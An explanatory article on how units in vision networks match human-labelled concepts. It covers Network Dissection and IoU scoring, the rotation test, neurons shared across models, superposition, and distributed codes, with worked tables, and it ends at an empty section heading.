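# How units and concepts match in vision networks: concepts spread over several units, and units with no concept

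## Units, concepts and how they are matched

An image-recognition network turns the pixels of a picture into an answer, such as "dog" or "kitchen", through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the answers are mostly right, without a programmer writing the rules, so nobody knows in advance what the numbers in the middle of the chain stand for. One way to find out is to examine the network's small components one at a time and look for a word that describes what each responds to, such as "dog" or "grass". Several research groups have built methods that do this automatically for whole layers at once.

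Labelling methods rarely pair each unit with exactly one concept and each concept with exactly one unit. Several units match the same concept, one unit matches several concepts, and some units and concepts have no match. These results depend partly on how matches are scored, so it helps to understand the scoring, and what the methods compare, before asking why they occur.

### Channels, neurons and activation maps

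Each layer of a network takes in the numbers the previous layer produced. In a convolutional network, the type that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, a layer consists of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the layer's input. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The resulting grid of numbers, one for each position, is the filter's activation map. A high number means the filter responded strongly at that position. Researchers call the filter's output a channel, and in practice they use "filter" and "channel" interchangeably.

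The maps get coarser with depth. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, has 512 channels. For an input image of 224 by 224 pixels, each channel produces a map of only 14 by 14 values, so neighbouring values are 16 pixels apart in the image. A channel at this depth can show which part of the image contains a dog, but not the dog's outline.

Vision transformers, the newer type, cut the image into square patches instead of sliding filters over it. They turn each patch into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step moves information between patches, and then a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each patch's list separately. Each neuron in the MLP gives one number per patch.

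Papers on vision transformers differ in what they count as a neuron. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labels the 768 outputs of the MLP at the end of each of a transformer's 12 blocks. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) instead uses the outputs of the MLP's first linear layer. These are different sets of values, so a neuron in one paper may not correspond to any neuron in another.

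Arranging a neuron's activations by the position of their patches gives a grid much like a channel's activation map. The grid can be read as a map only if each activation still relates to its own patch after the network has mixed information between patches. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that transformers keep spatial information in every layer except the last, which supports reading the grid as a map in those layers.

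Many labelling methods discard the map. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers often average the map, or take its maximum, to get one number per image. This is convenient, but while a single number can show that a channel is active on pictures with dogs in them, it can't show whether the channel responded to the dog or to the lawn under it.

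A unit is a channel or an MLP neuron, a component of a layer that gives one number at each position. Some authors use the word more broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any single number that can be computed from the input as a unit, including a weighted sum of many neurons. The narrow sense is the useful one here because the dispute is about whether single channels and neurons deserve special status. A weighted sum of a layer's units is called a direction, and a single unit is the direction in which all the weights but one are zero.

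### What counts as a concept

A concept is a property that people can name and mark in pictures, such as an object ("dog"), a part ("wheel"), a texture ("striped") or a colour ("red"). Yan and colleagues treat a concept as a function that takes an image and returns the probability that the property is present. For images that people have annotated, the function returns only 0 or 1, and it can do so for every pixel.

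Defined this way, concepts come from the people doing the labelling, and the network may or may not represent anything that corresponds to "wheel". The properties of the input that the network does represent are usually called features, whether or not people have names for them. Researchers use labelling methods to compare concepts with units and try to learn about features.

### Network Dissection, step by step

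Most later work builds on or disputes the method in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The method treats every channel of a convolutional network as a detector for one concept, then scores the channel on every concept in the researchers' set. The network needs no retraining, because the method only runs images through it and records each channel's output.

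The images come from Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing annotated collections. It holds 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories: objects, scenes, parts, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, annotators had marked the exact pixels. Scene and texture labels cover a whole image, and software assigned each pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel that a source collection marks as "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", as "leg" and, if the leg is black, as "black". The number of images per concept varies widely, with an average of 59,250 for a colour and 38 for a scene. Bau and colleagues included concepts with as few as 10 images.

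Grading begins with a cut-off, since activations are continuous numbers and annotations are yes or no. For each unit *k*, the method collects the activations at all positions of all images and finds the level *T* that only the top 0.5% exceed. Because each unit gets its own level, units with large activations and units with small ones are "on" over about the same total area. With maps of 14 by 14, the Broden images have about 12.4 million positions, of which about 62,000 exceed *T* for each unit. This is an average of roughly one position per image, although the positions are concentrated in the images that the unit responds to.

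Each activation map is coarser than the annotated image, so the method enlarges the map to the image's resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points smoothly. It then applies the cut-off *T* to the enlarged map. The result is a mask, *M*(*k*, *x*), which is the set of pixels in image *x* where unit *k* is on. The annotators' mask for concept *c* on the same image is *L*(*c*, *x*).

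The score compares the two masks by intersection over union, or IoU, the area they share divided by the area that either of them covers:

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*(*k*, *x*) ∩ *L*(*c*, *x*)| / Σ |*M*(*k*, *x*) ∪ *L*(*c*, *x*)|

The bars count pixels, and both sums run over the images *x* in the dataset. Some of the source collections lack some types of label, so the sums for "dog" use only images with at least one object annotation. Dataset-wide IoU adds up the pixel counts across images before dividing, which gives more weight to large, prominent examples. Suppose a unit's mask shares 900 pixels with a large dog in one picture, out of 1,000 that either mask covers, and completely misses a 10-pixel dog in another. The dataset-wide score is 900/1,010, or about 0.89, whereas the average of the two pictures' separate scores is 0.45.

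A toy case from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why to use IoU rather than a simpler measure, such as the share of a unit's strongest images that show a dog. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active on only the first three. All three activating pictures show a pet, and all three show an animal, so this measure cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal". The share of a concept's pictures that activate the unit is only a half for "animal", but it is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat", so it cannot distinguish those three. IoU combines both measures and gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

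They also tested 18 metrics more systematically. In one test they deleted half of a concept's labels at random, and in another they doubled the labels at random, checking each time whether the score fell as it should. IoU was one of only five metrics that reliably passed both tests, so it is a sensible basic measure, whatever other problems there are with using it to label units.

Bau and colleagues then call unit *k* a detector for concept *c* if the IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is fairly low, since two masks of equal size reach it when about 8% of each lies inside the other. But even the best units score far below 1. Among the matches that Bau and colleagues display for ResNet-152, a much deeper convolutional network, the top unit for "train" scores 0.293 and the top unit for "house" 0.142. This is partly because a unit may respond to only part of an object. A unit that responds only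 to dogs' heads locates dogs very well, but every pixel of body and leg that it leaves out still counts in the union and lowers its IoU. Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

If a unit scores above 0.04 for more than one concept, Bau and colleagues label it with only the highest-scoring concept. They summarize a layer by counting the different concepts among its labels, which they call the number of unique detectors. Ten units labelled "dog" are ten detectors but add only one to this count.

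In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) kept the top 1% of activations, up from 0.5% in the 2017 version, and used 1,825 concepts marked by a segmentation model instead of human annotators. They still left out matches below 4%. Counts of labelled units from the 2017 and 2020 versions therefore measure slightly different things.

Neurons can also be labelled without pixel masks. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled those in their transformers with CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to score how well a text fits a picture. CLIP scores a list of 20,000 common English words against every probe image, and each neuron gets the word that best fits the images on which it is most active. This allows a wider vocabulary, but the method does not check where in the image the neuron responded. As before, a threshold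 determines which labels to trust, and the number of different words is counted separately.

### A worked table

The following table gives made-up IoU scores for a layer with four units and a vocabulary of four concepts. The threshold is 0.04.

| | dog | cat | grass | wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Unit 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Unit 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
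| Unit 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Network Dissection works row by row, labeling each unit with its highest-scoring concept if the score is high enough. Units 1 and 2 are both labeled dog, and unit 3 is labeled grass. Unit 4 gets no label because its highest score is only 0.03. The layer therefore has three detectors, which count as two unique detectors because they cover only two concepts, dog and grass.

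That summary omits cat because of the top-label rule, even though unit 1 is well above the threshold for cat and matches cats better than unit 2 matches dogs. Counting every concept for which some unit passes 0.04 would give three concepts for the same network (dog, cat and grass).

Reading the same table column by column gives the best unit for each concept. Unit 1, labelled "dog" in the row-by-row reading, is the best unit for both dog and cat. Unit 3 is the best unit for grass. Wheel's highest score is 0.03, in unit 4, so wheel has no detector.

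All the ways of departing from one-to-one are in this little table.

It is common in real networks for several units to match one concept, as with "dog". In the ResNet-152 above, the second-best dog unit scores nearly as high as the best (0.193 against 0.216). In the first layer of one of the transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues studied, "green" appeared as a label 19 times. Units that share a label may still do different things. Two units might respond to different dog breeds, or one to a dog's head and the other to its flank, and both be labelled "dog" because the vocabulary has no more specific term.

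Unit 1 matches several concepts, but the scores alone don't show why. It might respond to furry four-legged animals in general, which the vocabulary splits into dogs and cats, or it might respond to dogs and cats separately. Real units can match concepts that are less obviously related. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) searches for the logical combination of concepts that best fits each unit. For one unit in a ResNet18, it found "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", with an IoU of 0.0466. These concepts may share a feature, perhaps a flat coloured expanse with an edge, but the connection isn't obvious. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

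Unit 4 has no concept because its mask does not coincide with anything on the test's list. The unit is not idle, since every unit is, by construction, on for its top 0.5% of positions. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, warn that a unit which matches an understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. Unlabelled units can be numerous. Dorszewski and colleagues kept labels for, on average, 309 to 331 of the 768 neurons in a transformer layer, but they had set the threshold at the layer's mean score, which almost guaranteed a large unlabelled share.

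No single unit in the layer picks out wheels. The network might still distinguish wheels from everything else using several units together, but a table of single-unit scores would not show this.

Some mismatch between units and concepts is bound to happen in any real layer, whatever the network has learned. AlexNet, an early convolutional network that Bau and colleagues studied closely, has 256 channels in its last convolutional layer, so at least 941 of 1,197 concepts must go without a unit of their own. Bau and colleagues describe one-to-one matching as an ideal and say they expected inner layers to fall short of it. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which deals with networks for tabular data, also describes concepts spread over several neurons and neurons serving several concepts as frequent.

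### Two questions, two maps

The row reading asks which concept fits a given unit. The column reading asks which unit fits a given concept. They sound like the same question, and in a one-to-one world they would have the same answers. In symbols, with "argmax" for "the choice that gives the highest value":

label(*k*) = argmax over *c* of IoU(*k*, *c*)

best unit(*c*) = argmax over *k* of IoU(*k*, *c*)

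With the threshold applied, the rows of the invented table give the links 1–dog, 2–dog and 3–grass, and the columns give dog–1, cat–1 and grass–3. Only the links between unit 1 and dog and between unit 3 and grass appear on both lists. Unit 2 is a dog detector by row, but matching by column misses it because unit 1 scores higher on dog. Cat is matched to unit 1 by column but does not appear in the row matches.

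Most labelling methods ask the row question, which is what concept best matches a given unit. Yan and colleagues define "neuron identification" as a search for the concept with the highest similarity to a given neuron, and they fit Network Dissection and its successors into that formula. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) asked the column question by picking the best single filter for each Broden concept. They found that some filters were best for many concepts and others for none. If no threshold is applied, some overlap is unavoidable in a layer with fewer units than concepts, because every concept gets a best unit and some units must therefore be best for more than one concept. The row question has the opposite bias, because it gives each unit only one label, so a unit that matches two concepts appears to match only one.

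Whether to read the table by row or by column depends on the question. An engineer who sees that unit 1 was highly active just before a mistake needs unit 1's row. An auditor who wants to know whether any unit responds to wheelchairs needs the wheelchair column, because a unit can respond to wheelchairs even if "wheelchair" is not among the row labels. Claims such as "this network has a dog neuron" tend to blur the two readings. Dog is unit 2's best label, but another unit matches dog better, so the claim is true of unit 2 only when the table is read by row.

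Neither reading explains where the mismatches come from, and researchers have proposed four views. The first is that training aligns concepts with single units, though incompletely. The main evidence is that Bau and colleagues found far fewer labels when they replaced the units with random mixtures of them. The second, which Fong and Vedaldi defend, is that a network normally represents a concept by a weighted combination of units, so even the best single unit captures only part of it. The third, superposition, is that a layer stores more features than it has units, as overlapping directions, and that single units look muddled because each takes part in several features. The fourth is that the labels create part of the mismatch, because a different vocabulary, probe dataset or threshold would give the same units different names.

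## The case for single units

If the first of the four views is right, a network's own units form a meaningful set of axes, and labeling a unit "dog" describes structure the network learned in training. Training doesn't have to produce such units, since a layer could represent every concept as a mixture of all its units. The view requires single units to match concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures of units do, but it doesn't require a unit for every concept or a concept for every unit.

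### Detectors that nobody asked for

Some of the earliest evidence comes from networks that learned to recognize scenes. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained convolutional networks to name the type of place in a photograph. The training labels didn't include objects, but some of the inner units became object detectors, including one that responds to table lamps. They reason that scenes are made of objects, so a network that has to tell a bedroom from a kitchen does better if it can pick out beds and stoves.

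The task also affects which detectors appear. Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on places than in the same designs trained on ImageNet, 1.2 million photographs sorted by object. A network trained to colour in grey photographs, which never received colour as input, had almost no colour detectors. In an AlexNet trained on places, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each.

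In the longer account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, retrained it to recognise places, and tracked how individual channels changed. One channel switched from white dogs to waterfalls, and two others switched from dogs to horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. Just over half of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 96 switched to something with a similar shape, texture or colour. These results would be hard to explain if the labels were accidents of the scoring.

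Bau and colleagues used paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check whether the labels were right. The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205, which has 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. People had already written short descriptions of each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most. New raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. A unit counted as interpretable if they accepted the human-written description. For the interpretable units, raters also judged the label from Network Dissection, without knowing whether a person or the method had produced it.

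| Layer of AlexNet | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The last row, for the final convolutional layer (conv5), shows the strongest result. Three quarters of its channels had a description that people accepted, and 114 of those 194 channels were object units. The automatic labels did best on scenes (86%) and worst on textures (39%). Some of the wrong labels were close. For one conv4 channel, the human description was "windows" and the automatic label was "chequered".

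If 71% of the 194 labels are good, about 138 of the layer's 256 channels, a little over half, have an automatic label that people accept. That is a lot for a network that nobody designed to be readable, but well short of one concept per unit. The check is also lenient, because raters saw only the regions where a channel was most active, so a channel that responds strongly to lamps and weakly to five other things would pass as a lamp detector.

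### Are random directions just as good?

People are good at finding a common theme in fifteen pictures, and the rating study had no comparison group. Perhaps almost any mixture of channels would produce a set of top images with a plausible theme. If so, the individual channels would not be special, and their labels would only reflect people's skill at finding themes.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used several methods of unit analysis and found "no distinction" between single units in the higher layers and random linear combinations of those units. They concluded that the meaning is in the space the units span together rather than in the individual units. For a few years this was the default assumption.

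Bau and colleagues tested the case for single units by rotating a layer. For example, if a layer had only two channels, one for dog and one for grass, a 45-degree rotation would replace them with (dog + grass)/√2 and (grass − dog)/√2. Neither new channel would match a single concept, but no information would be lost, because rotating back by 45 degrees recovers the originals.

They did the same to conv5, with a random rotation *Q* of all 256 channels at every position of the map. Write *f*(*x*) for the layer's output on image *x*, and *g* for the rest of the network. If the next step first applies the reverse rotation, *Q*ᵀ, the network computes

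*g*(*Q*ᵀ*Q f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)),

which is exactly what it computed before. The rotated network therefore gives the same answer to every image. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, Network Dissection should also find about as many unique detectors as before, though perhaps for different concepts. It found 80% fewer. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the count fell further the more they turned the layer.

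Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both, and dropped more in the places network, which had more to begin with. To test whether a network can learn from rotated features, they froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated features and 51.9% with the original ones, so the upper layers could use either.

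The same experiments suggest how two competent groups could disagree. Some random mixtures looked convincing. The best "head" detector in the rotated layer, for example, had very consistent top images but a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single channel. A group that compared units with mixtures only by their top images could easily miss the difference.

I think the rotation test shows that the original axes are special, at least in AlexNet. It is weaker evidence that single units are the best place to look for a concept, because it compares them only with random mixtures. Each rotated channel mixes all 256 original channels with squared weights that add up to 1, so a typical weight is only about 1/16. If the network represented "dog" by three channels acting together, a random rotation would scramble that combination too, and the number of detectors would fall just as it did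 in the test. To find out whether single units are the best place to look, researchers have to compare them with combinations chosen to fit the concept.

The test doesn't show that each concept has its own unit either. Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors when they widened conv5 from 256 to 768 channels, but no significant further increase at 1,024 or 2,048. If every new channel detected a new concept, the count would have kept rising until every concept in the probe dataset had a detector. A good match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examines that question by switching units off.

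### Why the axes might be special

If the upper layers can work with rotated features, something else must explain why training aligns concepts with channels. The usual candidate is the nonlinearity. After a convolution, AlexNet applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit) to each channel separately, keeping positive values and replacing negative ones with zero.

Take two channels with the values 1 and −1. The ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, which gives √2 and 0. The ReLU leaves both of these alone, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 again. The order of the two steps changes the result, so a rotation before the ReLU makes a different network. Without the ReLU, the next layer's weights could absorb any rotation, and the network would compute the same thing whichever axes it used. (Bau and colleagues avoided the problem by rotating the layer's finished output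 and undoing the rotation before the next layer.)

This explains why channels differ from other directions, but not why concepts should lie along them. Zhou and Klindt (2026) offer an explanation for the latter in *Complete or Sparse*. They assume that every image comes from hidden variables, or latents, and that a network learns to classify the images. They prove that if the layer has enough units, the best possible classifier recovers the latents up to a linear mixture. The part of the representation that affects the answer is *Az*, where *z* is the list of latents and *A* is a matrix of mixing weights. Each unit could still mix all the latents.

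Zhou and Klindt then add further conditions. The layer has exactly as many units as there are latents, latents and activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations while keeping their variance fixed. Under these conditions the best solution is

*h*(*z*) = *DPz*,

where *h*(*z*) is the list of activations, *P* only reorders the latents and *D* only rescales them. Each unit then carries exactly one latent.

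An example with two independent latents, each with mean 1 and variance 1, shows why mixing latents in one unit is inefficient. The energy of a unit is its average squared activation, which equals its variance plus the square of its mean. A unit that carries only the first latent has energy 1 + 1 = 2. A unit that carries (first + second)/√2 has the same variance, but its mean is √2, so its energy is 1 + 2 = 3. A unit that carries (first − second)/√2 would have mean 0 and energy of only 1, but its activation would often have to be negative, which a ReLU doesn't allow. Of the two remaining options, the unit that carries a single latent has the lower energy.

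In tests with small networks on artificial data, all of the networks recovered the latents almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. Only those with both a ReLU output and sparse, non-negative latents ended up with one latent per unit, and they did so slowly. When the latents were spread over a sphere, the units stayed mixed even with a ReLU. The popular explanation that ReLU makes the axes special is therefore incomplete, because the distribution of the latents also matters.

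Extending this result to photographs is a big step. Nobody knows how many latents a photograph has, or whether latents in this sense exist at all. Zhou and Klindt call this the largest gap in their argument. When they allowed latents to go negative, the alignment got much worse. Their theorem for single units also doesn't apply if there are more latents than units, which seems likely for natural images.

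The ReLU argument also applies to some units better than others. In a vision transformer, a nonlinearity acts separately on each neuron in the middle of the MLP. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the MLP's final outputs, which are weighted sums of those neurons and don't pass through the nonlinearity. Labels on these outputs may still be useful, but the ReLU argument is no reason to expect concepts to line up with individual outputs.

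Bau and colleagues also found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activations during training, than in one trained without it. The normalized network was slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%). They guess that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. I'm not sure how general this effect is, because ResNet-152 has batch normalization throughout and still had more unique detectors than AlexNet, VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. But ResNet-152 is also much deeper and has a much wider last layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause.

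### The same units in different networks

If a network's axes were arbitrary, two networks trained separately would have different axes, and a unit in the first would not match any particular unit in the second. Finding matching units would be evidence that the axes reflect the data and the task. This test doesn't need a list of concepts, so its result doesn't depend on which concepts someone chose to include.

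Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet on places three times, with different random starting weights, and got similar numbers of detectors each time. This shows only that the amount of alignment is repeatable. Zhou and colleagues point to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2016), which compared units across networks directly and found that many of them converge on the same representations. Li and colleagues also found cases where one unit matches a group of units in the other network, or one group matches another. So even when two networks have the same design, a unit in one only sometimes has a single matching unit in the other.

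In the largest study of this kind, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call Rosetta neurons, which have similar activation patterns in independently trained models. Their vision models are transformers with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and they counted the neurons in the middle of each MLP, where the nonlinearity acts.

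In each comparison, Dravid and colleagues pair an image generator with a model that analyses images. The generator produces 50,000 pictures spread evenly over the ImageNet categories, and the second model processes them. The researchers then resize the two models' activation maps to a common grid and correlate every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, over all positions of all pictures.

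Mutual nearest-neighbour matching pairs a neuron in one model with a neuron in another only if each is the other's best match. Suppose neuron A1 in the first model correlates best with B7 in the second, but B7 correlates best with A4. A1 and B7 don't count as a pair, but A4 and B7 do if A4 also correlates best with B7.

Two checks suggest that the rule doesn't just produce pairs by chance, even though it has no minimum correlation. In untrained networks, Dravid and colleagues found very few pairs, and the number did not grow steadily with size. When they shuffled the positions in one model, so that the correlations compared unrelated parts of the pictures, only about 20 to 100 pairs were left. They also compared generated pictures with real photographs, using two models that can process both. At the larger sample sizes, generated pictures gave about 93% as many matches as photographs, and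 the two sets of matches overlapped substantially.

The rule can't show that matches are one-to-one, because it allows no other kind. If the second model has two nearly identical dog neurons, at most one of them can pair with the first model's dog neuron, and the other looks unshared. Dravid and colleagues also tried a looser rule, under which each neuron only has to be among the other's few best matches. This gave more pairs, as expected if Li and colleagues' one-to-many matches are common, but a looser rule always lets in some weak pairs too.

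### What happens in larger networks

Dravid and colleagues found that larger models have more shared neurons, but that the number grows more slowly than the models do. It follows a power law,

*R* = *c x*^α,

where *R* is the number of shared neurons, *x* is the average number of neurons in the two models, *c* is a constant that depends on the model families and α is an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 1, the shared neurons would keep pace with the total. At 0.6, ten times as many neurons give 10^0.6, or about four, times as many shared ones, so their share of all neurons falls to about 40% of what it was. The vision models run from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, a factor of 15. Over that range, an exponent of 0.6 means about five times as many shared neurons, and a share about a third as large.

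The fits are very close, with R² around 0.99, but each curve for vision has only three to five points. Among the generators, the largest models also come from different families than the smaller ones, so size isn't the only thing that varies. DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, shows no clear trend, although its predecessor DINOv2 does. Dravid and colleagues suspect an extra constraint in DINOv3's training, which pushes its inner representations towards their state earlier in training. If they're right, the recurrence of units depends on the training recipe and isn't a general law of vision networks.

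They explain the power law as a budgeting problem for a network in superposition, which can't give every feature its own neuron. Rank the features by importance, and let the importance of the feature at rank *r* fall off as *r*^(−β), with β above 1. Let *s*(*r*) measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. Making a muddled feature cleaner helps a lot and making a clean one cleaner helps less, so the benefit grows with log(1 + *s*(*r*)), and the total of all the *s*(*r*) can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons, *N*. The best way to spend the budget is

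*s*(*r*) = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for features ranked above the cut-off *r*₀, and 0 for the rest.

The most important features, up to the cut-off *r*₀, each dominate one neuron, while the many less important ones share neurons. A neuron dominated by one feature will be similar in two networks, but each network mixes the less important features differently, so only the first kind of neuron has a match in the other network. The number of matched neurons and *r*₀ therefore both grow as *N*^(1/β).

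This reproduces the shape of the curve, and exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would put β between about 1.4 and 2. But nobody has measured β independently, so the theory fits the exponent without predicting it. The theory also predicts that as networks grow, the shared neurons will become cleaner, because the budget for the top features keeps increasing, and the remaining neurons will become more mixed. Checking this would be a better test of the theory.

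To test this, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, the 20 pictures that most activated a neuron, along with its activation maps, and asked whether one coherent visual feature explained them all. For each model they tested five groups of 100 shared neurons and five groups of 100 others. In OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images, the proportion of neurons judged to have a single feature rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the others. DINOv2 and the image generators showed the same pattern.

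In a separate test of this ability, GPT-5.4 saw a neuron's top 20 pictures and had to predict which of ten new ones would activate it. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That's decent, but the test was fairly easy, because the five incorrect choices came from the half of the pictures that activated the neuron least. The instructions for passing a neuron were also lenient. They allowed a pattern that "may not be easily nameable", so a shared, clean neuron in this study needn't match any concept on a list like Broden's.

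These results seem to conflict with earlier work. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that units were no more interpretable in larger vision models. If shared neurons get cleaner with size, why did that study find no improvement?

The growing mixed population could explain why improvement in the shared neurons doesn't show up in a random sample. In an invented example, 10% of the neurons in a small model are shared, and 60% of these respond to a single feature, compared with 40% of the others. The average over all neurons is 42%. If the model becomes 15 times larger and the number of shared neurons grows as model size to the power 0.6, they make up only 3.4% of the total. Even if 80% of them now respond to a single feature, the average is 41% when the others stay at 40%, so someone who samples neurons at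 random would see almost no change. If the others get worse, as Dravid and colleagues report, the average would fall further.

So the two findings are compatible, but I don't think anyone has shown that this is what happened. The studies used different models and different ways of judging a unit. A direct test would have the same judges rate shared and unshared units separately, in the same set of small and large networks.

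Zhou and Klindt tested the link between sharing and interpretability in a way that doesn't involve size. They used four vision networks, two convolutional (VGG-19 and ResNet-50) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and a small DINOv2). For each unit, they computed its highest correlation with any unit in another network and an automatic interpretability score that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published in 2024. In all twelve ordered pairs of networks, the more interpretable units tended to have closer counterparts in the other network. This held even between a convolutional network and a transformer, whose units have little in common by design.

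Zhou and Klindt see this as a prediction of their theory, since two networks that have isolated the same latent should have matching units for it. But the result could also reflect visual simplicity. A unit that responds to plain green areas would be easy to interpret and easy to match because green is a simple property that any vision network can pick up. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing units of similar visual complexity. Zhou and Klindt also ran the test on neurons recorded from the visual cortex of two macaques. The correlations were again positive (0.158 and 0.135), but with 58 neurons from one animal and 110 from the other, neither was statistically significant.

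## The case that a concept is a combination of units

The rotation test compares single units with random mixtures of channels, which are easy to outperform. A mixture with weights fitted to one concept is a much harder test. On the second view of the mismatch, such a mixture usually matches the concept better than a single unit does, because the concept lies in the joint activity of several units, known as a distributed code.

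### A dog in three units

Suppose dogs cover 100 positions in a layer's activation maps, counted over the whole probe dataset. Unit A is on at 40 of these positions and at 10 positions without a dog. Unit B is on at 40 other dog positions and at 10 other positions without a dog. Unit C, which perhaps responds to sheep, is never on at a dog position, but it is on at 15 of the 20 positions where A or B is on without a dog.

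| Units used | Dog positions found | False positions | IoU with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 40/110 = 0.36 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 40/110 = 0.36 |
| C | 0 | 15 | 0/115 = 0 |
| A + B | 80 | 20 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| A + B − C | 80 | 5 | 80/105 = 0.76 |

In the last row, A and B have a weight of 1, C has a weight of −1, and a position counts as dog if the weighted sum is above zero. Where A and C are both on, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so the position doesn't count as dog. This removes 15 of the 20 mistakes without losing any dogs.

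A method that scores units one at a time would never connect unit C with dogs. But the layer separates dogs from everything else better with C than without it, so C is part of the code for "dog". A unit that scores zero for a concept can therefore still help represent it.

### How units come to share a concept

The simplest case is duplicate units, which are on for the same thing in the same places, so adding a copy of A to A would leave the IoU at 0.36. A copy can still be useful as a spare. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-13 networks with and without drop-out, which switches off random units at each training step. Drop-out made the channels more alike, as one would expect if any of them can be switched off during training. Two ResNets showed little of this effect.

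A and B could instead respond to different kinds of dog, such as terriers and greyhounds, or to dogs in different poses. Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred channels related to dogs in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50v2, a more extensively trained version of ResNet-50. Many of these channels probably respond to different kinds of dog rather than duplicate each other, since ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes. The same network has one channel for people wearing a hijab and another for people with dark skin, and both would get the label "person" in a coarse vocabulary.

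How finely a network splits a concept depends on its training. The Komondor is a dog with a white coat that looks like a mop. The less trained ResNet-50 uses a mop-like concept for both the dog and the household mop, while ResNet50v2 has one specifically for the dog.

Units can also respond to parts, with A responding to heads and B to flanks, or to partial evidence that has no everyday name. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Fong and Vedaldi found a filter that seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals. It provides evidence for "sheep", "cow" and "horse" but can't distinguish between them. Similarly, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how features in one layer feed the next in DINOv2, CLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet, and finds that features for lines at several angles combine into curve detectors. These are learned features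 rather than single neurons, so they illustrate partial evidence but don't show how common it is among units.

Finally, activity in some units, such as C, counts against a concept. The concept then isn't located in any one unit, because what A's activity means depends on whether C is also active.

One concept can involve all of these at once, but switching off a unit has a different effect in each case. If A has a duplicate, switching A off should change little. If A detects terriers, the network should stop recognizing terriers but still recognize greyhounds. If A detects heads, the network's confidence should drop slightly for most dogs. Switching off C should make the network label other things as dogs.

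### Net2Vec, step by step

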